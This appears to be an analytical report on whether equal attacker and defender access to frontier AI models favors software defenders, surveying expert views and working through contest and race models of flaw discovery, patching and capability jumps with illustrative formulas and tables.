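# Does Equal Access to Frontier AI Favor Defenders as Capabilities Rise?

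## The claim that equal access favors defenders, and the objection to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) models like those behind chatbots can now read a program's code and find mistakes that would let an intruder in. A company can use this ability to repair its product, and a criminal can use it to break in. Some security experts hold that the company gains more when both have equally capable models, because it can search first, can usually spend more, and needs to repair each mistake only once. The objection is that each stronger model exposes mistakes that the previous one missed, so the company stays ahead only if models stop improving. This dispute matters to AI developers deciding whom to give a new model to, and to governments deciding whether to restrict it.

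### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a company makes a web browser, a criminal group wants to take over the computers of people who use it, and both have the same AI model.

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker could use to make it do what its owner does not want. A browser's image code might copy a picture into memory without checking its size, so that an oversized picture spills into memory that holds something else. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, in this case a picture built so that the spilled data makes the browser run the attacker's instructions. Finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate jobs, and a single flaw is often not enough. Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer for Firefox at Mozilla, explains in *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) that Firefox runs each website in its own closed-off process, called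 a sandbox, so attackers try to combine a flaw in the code that draws the page with another in the sandbox.

A patch is a code change that removes a flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about or has learned about too recently to patch. A criminal group with an exploit for a zero-day in the browser can attack even up-to-date copies.

After a patch is released, systems remain vulnerable until users install it, a delay called the patch gap. The release also helps attackers, who can compare the software before and after the fix to learn what the flaw was, a technique called patch diffing. This can reveal a flaw they had missed entirely. The Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* puts the normal delay in fixing critical flaws at 30 to 60 days in many organizations.

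Attackers may need only hours to work out how to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. *Is the internet still safe?*, in the Hindustan Times, describes a flaw that let an attacker take control of machines running PHP, a programming language that underpins tens of millions of web applications. Two members of a cyber-defense consortium led by the AI company OpenAI had found it independently. Defenders got 18 hours' notice of the patch so they could install it at once. Within that time, somebody accidentally released a video demonstrating the flaw, and outsiders used AI tools to work out an attack from it. A security company then published its own version of the fix six hours early. Governments had already advised affected organizations to take their systems offline, and several European government websites became unavailable.

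### What equal access can mean

Equal access can mean the same model, the same date of access or the same budget, and these come apart in practice.

The browser company and the criminal group may get different results from the same model because a model needs a harness, the surrounding software and workflow that direct its search and check its results. A good harness takes the model through the browser's code part by part and tests whether each flaw it reports is real. The group may also face refusals that the company does not. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey that over 100 experts helped produce, describes how AI developers block accounts linked to known attackers, screen requests for signs of misuse, and reserve some products for vetted organizations. It adds that an attacker can avoid all such oversight by using a capable open-weight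 model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

Timing is a separate matter. If the company gets a model in April and the group gets the same model in July, the company has a head start, a period in which defenders have a new model and attackers do not. In 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies and researchers a specialized version of its Claude model under Project Glasswing, according to the Times Leader editors.

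Each run of a model uses computing time, which costs money, so a party with a larger budget can cover more code or go over the same code again to try to catch what an earlier run missed.

The useful definition of symmetric access in this debate is that attackers and defenders can use equally capable models at the same time. The definition must allow their budgets and skill to differ, because part of the case for defenders is that they can outspend attackers.

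"Favors defenders" can mean two things. The weaker claim is that AI shifts the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed relative to what the defender spends. That balance could move toward defenders and still leave attackers winning, at greater expense. The stronger claim is that software becomes defense-dominant, meaning that attackers with realistic budgets usually fail against defenders who make a normal effort. Holley's account of the past gives a baseline for both claims. He writes that makers of hardened software such as browsers had given up on bringing exploits to zero and instead tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them.

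*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) treats access to AI advances separately from the size of those advances. It lists forty-four ways AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that the field is too varied for a general verdict on whether AI favors offense or defense. That is a good reason not to generalize too far from the browser example, which is in several respects the best case for defenders.

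### The argument for defenders

Its proponents seldom set out the whole argument. Put together from their various statements, it has five premises.

1. The same model finds for the defender whatever it finds for the attacker. If the criminal group can point a model at the browser and get back a flaw, the company can do the same. This is only roughly true, since a model may find a flaw on one run and miss it on the next, and two equally thorough searches can return different lists. The group could get lucky with a flaw that the company's search passed over. Experiments in which researchers set the same AI to both attack and defend bear on this premise, and so do mathematical models of two parties searching one program.

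2. The defender can search first, with the source code and before release. The company sees each new version of its browser before anyone outside does, and it can read the code as its programmers wrote it. Bengio and colleagues supply some support when they note that AI results on tests with source code do not reliably carry over to settings where the attacker cannot see it. The advantage is smaller for programs like Firefox, whose code is public, and it is missing for software that people are already using, where both sides start on the day the model arrives. Controlled tests bear on the value of source code, and the 2026 record of AI-assisted patching on the value of going first.

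3. The defender can spend more. Extra spending lets the company repeat its search until little is left that a smaller search could turn up, which makes up for the element of luck in premise 1. A big browser maker can probably outspend most criminals. A volunteer who maintains a small software library cannot, and the attacker chooses the target. The think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), in *Tipping the Scales* (2025), counts the growing cost of running the most capable models among the developments that may lead AI to help attackers disproportionately. Data on defenders' money and staff bear on this premise.

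4. A fixed flaw stays fixed. Each patch takes something away from the group for good, so the company's work accumulates while the group's opportunities shrink. That requires a limited stock of flaws and a slow supply of new ones. AI may speed up the supply: the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in an update of October 2025, warns that AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities into widely used applications. Long records of how many flaws people have found in a program, year after year, bear on whether the stock runs down.

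5. Fixes reach users in time. Browsers mostly update themselves. Much other software waits for an administrator, and some of it never gets the patch. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), the name for companies at this end of the range is "trailing-edge organizations": they depend on old software, have thin security staff and struggle to follow good practice. According to that paper, most companies are in this position. The 2026 patching record bears on this premise, as do models of the race between installing a fix and exploiting the flaw.

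If all five premises hold, the company has already fixed every flaw in the browser that the criminal group's model could find, and users are running the repaired version. If the last premise fails, the other four may even hurt the defender, because the group can learn from each patch about a flaw that remains on machines nobody has updated.

### Who holds the view, and on what conditions

Holley makes the most ambitious version of the claim. His team had used two successive Claude models on Firefox, with the first leading to fixes for 22 flaws and the second to fixes for 271. He concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

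Holley notes that defenders' main automatic method used to be fuzzing, which feeds a program many odd inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing reaches some parts of the code much better than others. Elite human researchers can find flaws it misses, largely by reasoning through the source code, but they are few and slow. Holley argues that this gap between human and machine discovery helped attackers, because an attacker can put many months of costly human labor into finding one flaw, while a defender would have to put the same effort into every part of the program. Once machines can find every flaw that people can, he argues, discovery becomes cheap for everyone and the attacker's advantage erodes.

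Holley's argument also depends on the claims that the newer model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, had so far missed no category or complexity of flaw that humans can find, and that it had found nothing an elite human researcher could not have found. Based on the second claim, he expects no future model to uncover kinds of flaw beyond human understanding. He reasons that Firefox is complex, but its programmers built it in modules so that people could reason about whether it is correct. He concludes that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can find them all.

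He cautions, however, that if AI writes more and more of the code, programs may outgrow human comprehension, and the complexity of their flaws could then rise as fast as the ability to find them, or faster. Critical software has to stay comprehensible to people. In this sense, the ceiling depends on how people write software today.

Holley's report carries weight because he knows the program and its history of attacks as few outsiders do. But it describes one well-staffed team's first round with a new model, in collaboration with the company that sells it. His engineers judged whether a human could have found a given flaw only after the model had shown it to them, and hindsight makes flaws look easier to find. Even if this model found no flaws beyond human reach, a later one might.

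The security technologist Bruce Schneier reached a similar view earlier and states it more cautiously. In *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities* (2024) he imagined AI search as a standard part of programming tools, so that companies remove flaws before shipping software. He limited the prediction to "easily findable" flaws, since theoretical results rule out finding all of them. He also expected an awkward period in which all old code is vulnerable while new code is secure. When Mozilla announced its results, he agreed with Holley in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favors defenders, assuming that they can patch and can push the patches out to users quickly. Schneier's conclusion depends on that assumption, which is premise 5.

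Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, based the claim on defenders' greater resources in a July 2024 letter defending the open release of Meta's Llama models. He wrote that if everyone has similar generations of models, "governments and institutions with more compute resources will be able to check bad actors" who have less, as quoted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*. The Columbia Journalism Review highlighted the same argument and contrasted it with the worries of Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to speak about the technology's dangers.

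Zuckerberg's argument depends on equal models and unequal budgets, so it is a case for premise 3. It does not explain how the larger party's computing power would protect the smaller one. A government with a vast data center does not patch the browser or install updates at a dental practice. Fortune (2025), reviewing the dispute a year later, also pointed out that most leading laboratories keep their models private partly to protect their revenue, whereas Zuckerberg had said that Meta's business did not rely on selling access to models. Fortune summarizes the opposing safety argument as the concern that open release of powerful models could increase misuse, including cyberattacks.

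### The objection from rising capability

Everything so far describes one model. The objection concerns what happens when a better one arrives.

A model's reachable flaws are those it can find with a given budget and tools. Suppose the browser contains 1,000 flaws and the current model can reach 300 of them. The company finds and patches all 300, its users install the patches, and the criminal group, searching with the same model, finds none. Then a new model arrives that can reach 500. The arrival of a model that can find flaws its predecessors could not is called a capability jump. Both the company and the group can now find 200 flaws that no one's AI could find the day before. The group needs perhaps two of them, one in the page-drawing code and one in the sandbox, while the company has to find all 200, write and test the patches, and wait for its users to install them.

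These numbers are invented, but the argument does not depend on them. If R₁ is the set of flaws that the old model can find and R₂ is the larger set that the new model can find, even a perfect defender starts the new round with every flaw in R₂ but not in R₁ unpatched. The old work still helps, since without it the group would have 500 targets instead of 200, but the company loses the benefit of having gone first. Under symmetric access, neither side can search the existing program with the new model before the other, so premise 2 holds only for code that the company has not yet released.

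Firefox gives the objection some support, since it received 22 fixes after one model reviewed it and 271 after a better one did. A commenter on Schneier's 2026 post called the larger figure a minimum because it came from an initial evaluation.

The argument does not fully support the familiar conclusion that defenders stay ahead only during a capability plateau, when the best available models stop getting better at finding flaws. That conclusion assumes that every jump in capability exposes a new supply of flaws worth finding. If the number of flaws is finite and new code adds few, each jump leaves fewer to find, and eventually a better model finds almost none. If Holley is right about the ceiling, that point is fairly close. A short head start at each jump would help defenders, because the company could fix the new flaws before the group could look for them, although access would then no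 longer be equal. A better model may also write patches faster.

However, a stronger model might turn a flaw that everyone had dismissed as harmless into a working exploit, so after a jump in capability a company may need to reconsider known flaws it had left alone. Jumps may also come more often than slow users update, in which case some machines never catch up. How much the objection weakens the defenders' case therefore depends on how many exploitable flaws each jump adds, how often jumps come, and how long it takes to find and fix flaws and install the fixes.

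A simpler worry doesn't depend on a jump in capabilities. A reader who works for a home-theater equipment maker raised it in a comment on Schneier's 2024 post. He wrote that finding a bug is often much cheaper than fixing it, testing the fix and making sure nothing else broke. If the vendor and the hacker get the same list of flaws at the same moment, the hacker has opportunities to attack while the vendor has urgent repairs to make. He compared this to giving police and burglars a constantly updated list of every unlocked door in the neighborhood. A blog comment isn't evidence of how large the effect is, but this one identifies an imbalance that would remain under equal access.

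### Contrary and mixed expert positions

The sharpest rejection of this claim is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper accepts that technology which favors defense should generally spread widely, but argues that AI often does not favor defense. Its examples are engineered diseases and attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Infrastructure operators may leave software unpatched for years or even decades because the machinery has to run without interruption, the developer has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. AI would let even novices automate the search for flaws in these systems. The paper calls it neither credible nor coherent for a nation to adopt a strategy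 of unrestricted release on the assumption that AI favors defense.

They make an exception for frequently updated software, such as Google's Chrome browser, so they and Holley roughly agree about browsers. They mainly dispute premise 5 of the argument that equal access favors defenders, and which software matters most. Both sides could be right if browsers became nearly flawless while water plants still ran code from 2005, but people who rely on those plants would still be at risk.

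In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (June 2026), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine judged that advances in AI are likely to favor attackers in the near term. An attacker's tasks, such as finding flaws, developing exploits and tricking people, are easier to compress into fewer steps than a defender's, which include checking alerts, coordinating teams, and changing a running system without breaking it. This reasoning has little to do with capability jumps. In the browser example, the group can hand much of its sequence of work to a model, while the company has to establish that each reported flaw is real and that the fix will not stop websites from working. Equal access to the same model may therefore speed up attackers more than defenders.

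In the longer run, the National Academies see a possible advantage for defenders, provided that investment and coordination continue. AI could let an organization test, patch and monitor its systems continuously, with a view of its own network that an outsider would find hard to match. This extends premise 2 from source code to running systems. They expect restrictions on access to advanced models only to buy some time, because capable models will spread anyway. Paul England, one of the co-authors, described the long-term outlook as "cautiously optimistic" in the news release by Galvin (2026), *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. The consultation gathers expert judgment and, by its own terms, contains no formal findings or recommendations. It also gives no date for the shift from the attackers' period to the defenders', which is what a policymaker would most want to know.

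The *International AI Safety Report* series leaves the question open. Its October 2025 update makes two old observations. An attacker needs to find only one critical flaw, while a defender who wants a guarantee has to find and patch them all. But an attack usually takes several actions, and each gives the defender a chance to notice. Most discussions quote only the first observation, which overstates the attacker's advantage, because a criminal group that gets through the browser still has to steal something without being caught.

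In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, and that the outcome depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. One of their examples is a disadvantage for defenders that equal access would not remove. A hospital or a power company cannot easily adopt an AI security tool without some assurance of its quality, and no standard way to provide that assurance exists, while criminals can use whatever works. The evidence they reviewed dates from before December 2025, so it does not cover Mozilla's work with the Claude models, which began in February 2026.

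## Contest models: more search on both sides, and the arrival of a better model

If a browser company and a criminal group both double the effort they put into searching the browser for flaws, the number of flaws that the group finds and the company misses could rise or fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that the result depends on how much the two sides were already searching. More effort helps the attacker at first and the defender later. This is the clearest formal support for the view that equal access favors defenders, but it assumes that the stock of flaws within reach stays the same, and a smarter AI model brings new flaws within reach.

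### What it means for a contest to scale

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, start from a contest success function, a tool economists use for conflicts in which two sides spend resources against each other. It takes the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, and gives the degree of success S that the attacker can expect:

E[S] = F(A, D)

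E is the expected value, the average over many attempts. Success could mean territory captured or zero-days acquired, and investment could mean dollars or units of capability.

Earlier writers on war often expressed the offense-defense balance as a single ratio. If the balance is 3:1, an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this definition implicitly assumes the ratio is the same at every level of spending, so that $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. But the ratio can change with spending. For example, a wall along a whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because attackers go through the gaps.

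They therefore define two measures that can change as spending grows. Success-from-a-ratio is the attacker's expected success when the defender spends R* times as much as the attacker:

F_R*(D) = F(D/R*, D)

Ratio-for-success is the defender's spending divided by the least that the attacker must spend to reach some chosen level of success S*:

R_S*(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

A higher value on either measure means an easier attack. Scaling is how these values change as D increases. Growth favors offense if they rise and defense if they fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe call a rise followed by a fall OD-scaling (offensive-then-defensive).

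Their model of a ground invasion shows the pattern. Suppose a front has ten points where an attack could come, the attacker must outnumber the defender two to one at a point to break through, and each point has room for at most one unit of troops per side. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it against a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With four units each, 0.8 gets through again, and with five, nothing does, because the defender then has half a unit at every point, enough to stop the one unit the attacker can fit there.

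### The model of software flaws

The software version replaces points on a front with flaws in a program. The attacker acquires a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has not found. Let N be the total number of flaws, and let one unit of effort buy one expected discovery. Then the number of zero-days that the attacker can expect is

E[S] = min{N, A} × (N − min{N, D}) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N, and the fraction is the share of flaws the defender has missed. Multiplying them is valid if the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, which the model assumes. It also makes the simplifying assumptions that no new flaws appear during the period and that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until no flaws are left.

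When both sides put in the same effort, each finds the same share p of the flaws, and the formula reduces to N·p·(1−p). The table gives the results for a program with 100 flaws, where finding them all takes 100 units of effort.

| Share each side finds (p) | Flaws that only the attacker has | Chance that the attacker has at least one | Effort the attacker needs to expect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | nearly 100% | 1.1 |
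| 50% | 25 | nearly 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | nearly 100% | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | 100 |

Doubling the effort on both sides from 10 units to 20 raises the number of flaws the attacker can use from 9 to 16, while doubling it from 45 to 90 cuts that number from about 25 to 9. At low effort the two sides look in different places and rarely find the same flaw, but at high effort the defender has already found nearly all the flaws the attacker finds, which makes them useless to the attacker.

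If the defender spends three times as much as the attacker, the attacker's gain at any given level of defensive effort is a third of what it would be with equal spending. That gain still peaks when the defender has found half of the flaws. A larger defensive budget therefore makes the period around the peak less dangerous, but both sides still have to pass through it.

The third column is less encouraging for the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe measure the expected number of zero-days, but a criminal group may need only one. Even when both sides find 99% of the flaws, the group still has a 63% chance of holding a flaw that the company missed. At 99.9%, the chance is about 10%. The defender's odds are better when an attack needs several flaws. If 50 of the 100 flaws are in the browser's page-drawing code and 50 are in its sandbox, and the group needs one of each, its chance at 99% is about 15%.

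The number of zero-days also matters only where usable flaws are scarce. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that more vulnerabilities are available than attackers can exploit. A fall from 25 zero-days to 9 may make no difference to an organization that still runs old, unpatched software.

The low end of the curve is consistent with security researcher Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that defensive searching does little good because attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws defenders find. In the model, if each side finds 1 of 100 flaws, the defender's work reduces the attacker's expected number of usable flaws from 1 to 0.99. Garfinkel and Dafoe disagree with Rescorla about what happens when both sides search much more.

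They also give four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling, which help in judging whether software qualifies. Full defensive coverage of a weak point must make it nearly useless to the attacker. Enough investment must let the defender cover every weak point. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be likely to find a gap. And the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every weak point, but have a real chance of success if it works at one of them.

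Missile defense probably fails the condition about covering every weak point, because interceptors start to interfere with one another. If the defender fires one interceptor at each attacking missile and 80% of interceptors hit, 20 missiles get through out of 100, and 40 out of 200. Scaling up both sides then helps the attacker without limit. The objection from rising capability is that software fails the same condition, because each better model gives the defender more weak points to cover.

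### When attackers choose how hard to search

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat both sides' investments as given. Real attackers decide whether searching is worth the money, and a newer model builds that in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) has the defender invest first and the attacker respond. The two race to find a vulnerability. The defender discovers it at rate m and repairs it at rate μ, and the attacker gives up searching once

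m × μ ≥ θ, where θ = v·r / c_A

v is the value of a compromise to the attacker, c_A is the cost of a unit of effort, and r is the amount of searching per unit of effort. Below the threshold, the attacker's chance of succeeding first is 1 − √(mμ/θ). A defender at 25% of the threshold loses half the time, and one at 81% loses 10% of the time.

In this model, defense dominates when the defender searches and repairs fast enough that searching is no longer worthwhile for the attacker, even if some flaws remain unfound. Before the defender reaches that threshold, a better defense can provoke more attacks. With the repair rate fixed, the attacker searches hardest when the defender is a quarter of the way to the threshold, so a rise in attempted attacks would not prove that the defense was failing.

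The formula gives less reason to expect equal access to favor defenders. If a better AI model doubles both the defender's discovery rate m and the attacker's yield r, both sides of the inequality double and the attacker's chance stays the same. Only faster repair, costlier attacks or a less valuable target would change it. Doubling both rates doesn't help the defender because the contest concerns a single vulnerability, so there is no stock of vulnerabilities to run down. The advantage that Garfinkel and Dafoe find for defenders at high effort comes entirely from that stock.

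Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, reaches a more worrying result with a model of break-ins rather than of flaw-finding. The chance q that an attacker breaches a system is

q = q₀·h(a) / [q₀·h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)·d·s)]

where q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, a and d are the attacker's and the defender's AI investments, and s scales the value of the defender's. The attacker's AI works in two ways. It strengthens attacks, through h(a), and it erodes the defender's tools, through δ(a), which shrinks as a grows. For example, an attacker facing a good alarm system may invest in evading it.

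With q₀ = 50%, h(a) = √(1+a), δ(a) = 2/(1+a) and s = 1, which satisfy Bono's conditions, the chance of a breach falls from 50% to 41% if each side invests 1 unit. It is 52% at 8 units each and 63% at 24 units each. Growth in investment therefore helps the defender first and the attacker later, the reverse of the 2019 result. This example uses only sample values and assumes equal investment. When Bono lets each side choose how much to invest, the outcome depends on how quickly the attacker's AI erodes the defense.

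The two models reach opposite conclusions because they describe different defenses. A program that watches a network for intruders gets worse as intruders learn to avoid it, but a bounds check in the browser's image code works just as well after the criminal group buys a better model. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result therefore applies where a fixed flaw stays fixed, and should not be extended to network monitoring. Bono adds that even companies that search their own systems for flaws cannot entirely avoid losing ground, because each change they make has to be safe for a running business. His main remedy is for defenders to share what they detect, so that an attack on one system helps to protect the others.

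### How far two searches overlap

Garfinkel and Dafoe's most questionable assumption for AI is that discoveries are uncorrelated. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows how much this assumption matters in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. In his example, a strong defensive AI finds and fixes one million flaws or attack techniques, and a weak offensive AI finds one thousand. If any of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in.

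Lohn does not say how many there are to find, but under the 2019 formula the weak attacker's expected successes depend on that number. If both sides draw at random from a pool of 2 million, the weak attacker expects 500 successes. With a pool of 1.1 million, it expects about 91. Even with a pool of 1,001,000, where the defender has missed only one in a thousand, the attacker expects about one.

Lohn then drops the assumption of random draws. If the defender's stronger AI finds everything the attacker's weaker one finds and more, the attacker gets nothing, so offense requires an equally capable AI. He adds that a campaign may require several flaws, and that each failed attempt may reveal a technique the attacker wanted to keep secret.

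Equal access puts the two sides somewhere between these cases. A given model finds some flaws on almost every run and others only occasionally, and this is true whoever is running it. Suppose that half of the 100 flaws are easy for the model, with a 90% chance of discovery in one run, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Each side finds 50 on average, as in the middle row of the table above. But the attacker now holds only 9 flaws that the defender lacks, instead of 25. In general the attacker's expected haul is

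N × [p(1−p) − V]

where p is the average chance of finding a flaw and V is the variance of that chance from one flaw to another. The more sharply a shared model divides flaws into those it always finds and those it never finds, the closer the haul gets to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected something like this. They suggested that highly optimized tools might make discoveries more correlated than human searches are, and their own robustness analysis found that correlation favors the defender. For this reason they called the short-run effect of automation ambiguous.

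A shared model gives less protection against hard flaws. If each side runs the model ten times instead of once, both find all the easy flaws and about 65% of the hard ones, and the expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses rises from 9 to about 11. At fifty runs each, that number falls well below one. The rise and fall that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe therefore still happens, but among the flaws that the model finds only occasionally. A larger budget helps the defender here, since ten runs against the attacker's one leave the attacker an expected 1.7 flaws.

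Having an equally capable model also protects the company less than having the same model as the criminal group. Suppose two AI models each find half of the flaws per run, but the flaws that are easy for one are hard for the other. If the company uses one and the group uses the other, the group expects to find 41 flaws that the company missed. If the company runs both, that number drops to 4.5. A company that relies on a single supplier's model is exposed to this gap because the group can pick whichever model the company isn't using.

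### More search and a smarter searcher

Two bloggers disagreed in April 2026 about what limits a search by AI. Drew Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* started from a test by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. AI models had to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model finished them. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process and developers charge for), which cost about $12,500 for Mythos. None of the models showed diminishing returns within that budget.

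Breunig concluded that security is becoming a matter of spending, and that a defender must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will. He compared this to proof of work, in which computers maintaining a cryptocurrency compete by guessing answers to a puzzle, and whoever can make more guesses tends to win.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who blogs as antirez, rejected the comparison. Enough guesses are certain to solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, but repeated runs of an AI model on the same code eventually cover every line of reasoning it is capable of, and after that its intelligence is the limit. His example is a flaw in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system. To identify it, a model has to understand that a missing check, an arithmetic overflow and a supposedly impossible branch of the code are dangerous only in combination. Sanfilippo reports that the weaker models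 he tried sometimes flagged the right lines for the wrong reasons, and that somewhat stronger ones were less likely to report a problem at all. He concludes that better models, and faster access to them, will matter more than computing power.

His evidence is one programmer's informal test on one flaw. Breunig's evidence comes from taking over a simulated network, which is a different task from searching a program for unknown flaws, so steady returns on one are weak evidence of steady returns on the other. Both positions can be true if spending raises the share of reachable flaws that a party finds and intelligence determines which flaws are reachable. Breunig wrote that his rule holds unless models reach the point of diminishing returns.

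This distinction limits how far the 2019 result applies to AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe apply their contest model to automated discovery by treating more efficient tools as a larger investment by both sides. That is right for an AI model that finds the same flaws faster or more cheaply, which moves both sides along one curve toward the end where defenders win. But a smarter AI model changes the contest success function itself, which the paper elsewhere distinguishes from progress that increases investment.

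In the earlier browser example, suppose that each side has independently found 99% of the old model's 300 reachable flaws. The group then holds about 3 flaws that the company lacks. When each side has found half of the 200 flaws that the new model adds, the group holds 50 of the new flaws that the company lacks. The company could not have prevented this by spending more on the old model, because that model had no chance of finding those 200.

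The 2019 result still holds for the end state. If the program has a fixed number of flaws and models keep improving until they can find nearly all of them, the defender wins. But the path there is a series of humps, and the result doesn't establish how many there are or how high they get. Garfinkel and Dafoe note a related limit of their general model, which has a single round in which both sides apply all their investment. They expected the pattern to hold over many rounds but had not explored the question in depth.

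### Repeated jumps in capability

A simple multi-round version shows what matters. It is an original illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

Each new model makes a batch of flaws possible to find. The company and the criminal group get the model on the same day and search independently. Each has found 10% of the batch by the end of the first month, 50% by the second, 90% by the third, 99% by the fourth and all of it by the fifth. A flaw disappears as soon as the company finds it, which ignores the time needed to repair it and install the fix. "Exposure" is the number of flaws that only the group has found. In three of the four cases below, new models keep arriving. In the last, no better model follows the first, but programmers keep adding code.

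| Month | 100 new flaws every 4 months | 100, then half as many each time, every 4 months | 100 new flaws every 2 months | 100 flaws once, plus 25 a month from new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 33.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 26 | 12 |
| 5 | 9 | 4.5 | 18 | 11 |
| 6 | 25 | 12.5 | 26 | 11 |
| 7 | 9 | 4.5 | 18 | 11 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 26 | 11 |

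When each jump in capability adds as many flaws as the last, exposure rises and falls in the same way every time. The company nearly wins every fourth month, and then the next model sets it back. It is ahead only between new models, as the objection from rising capability predicts.

When each jump adds half as many flaws as the one before, each peak in exposure is half as high as the last, falling from 25 with the first model to 0.8 with the sixth. Exposure heads toward zero even though models never stop improving, because all the jumps together add only 200 flaws.

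When the next model arrives before the search with the previous one is finished, the humps in exposure overlap. Exposure then swings between 18 and 26 and never approaches zero. With 100 new flaws every month, it would settle at 44.

On this schedule, the group alone holds each flaw for an expected 0.44 months. Long-run average exposure is therefore the number of newly reachable flaws per month multiplied by 0.44, which gives 11 for a hundred flaws every four months and 22 for a hundred every two. Splitting one jump of a hundred flaws into four monthly upgrades of 25 would leave the average at 11, but would remove both the peaks of 25 exposed flaws and the quiet months.

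### When defenders need a plateau

The rule extends to new code. Let J be the number of flaws per month that better models bring within reach in existing code, C the number of reachable flaws per month that new code adds, and T the average time, in months, that a flaw spends in the attacker's hands alone. Then

average exposure = (J + C) × T

A capability plateau sets J to zero. Whether defenders need one depends on whether J × T would shrink without it.

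Defenders need a plateau if better models keep exposing flaws at an undiminished rate and T does not fall. In a program that nobody changes, that rate must eventually fall because the number of flaws is finite, but this can take a long time. If a program has 1,000 hidden flaws and each model exposes 100, it would go through ten full humps, lasting more than three years at one model every four months. Defenders who had to wait that long would reasonably say that they needed a plateau. Discovery records from real programs are the best available check on whether J runs down.

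They can do without one if the batches shrink, or if T falls fast enough while J holds steady. A better model may search faster as well as deeper, and halving the schedule halves the exposure. Running several models or spending more than the attacker also shortens T. The attacker's exposure-free options need not reach zero either, if the remaining search costs the attacker more than it is worth.

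A head start affects T much more than any of these. If the company gets each model one month before the group, the total exposure from a batch of 100 flaws falls from 44 flaw-months to 11. With a two-month head start, it falls to 1.5. These figures apply if the group has nothing comparable in the meantime.

A plateau in AI capabilities does not always protect defenders. In the last column of the table, the models stop improving after the first one, but exposure still settles at 11, the same as the long-run average with a jump of 100 flaws every four months. With J at zero, exposure is C × T, so a plateau protects defenders only if new code adds few flaws or defenders find them quickly. Garfinkel and Dafoe attached a similar condition to their long-run forecast, that discovery would have to outpace the arrival of new vulnerabilities.

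*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue that fills and empties. It compares AI gains for attackers and defenders while keeping the arrival rate of new flaws fixed. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of search and patching, but it can miss the effect of AI coding assistants, which may raise the arrival rate.

The company can search its new code before attackers can, which shortens T. If it searches each addition with the best available model for a month before release, the 25 new flaws a month produce an average exposure of about 2.7 instead of 11. Two months of searching would reduce this to about 0.4. This approach works even when attackers have fully equal access to models, and for unreleased code it doesn't depend on a plateau.

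## Race models: finding, fixing and installing against finding and exploiting

The contest models above count a flaw as gone once the company finds it. In practice the company still has to write a fix, test it, release it and wait for people to install it, and the criminal group can attack the whole time. Six papers from 2026 model this race or parts of it. In most of them, giving both sides the same better AI does not help defenders by itself, because AI speeds up all of the attacker's steps but only some of the defender's. Some of these results no longer hold when one assumption changes.

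### The two paths

To use a flaw in the browser's image code, the group has to find it and build a working exploit. The company has to find the same flaw, write a fix, check that it doesn't break websites, ship it, and wait for millions of browsers to install it. The company cannot safely skip the testing, because a patch that crashes the browser for one user in a hundred is a serious failure. An exploit with the same failure rate would still be very useful to the group.

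Patch diffing gives the group another way to develop an exploit if it has not found the flaw itself. Releasing a patch therefore starts the repair of users' machines but also helps attackers locate the flaw.

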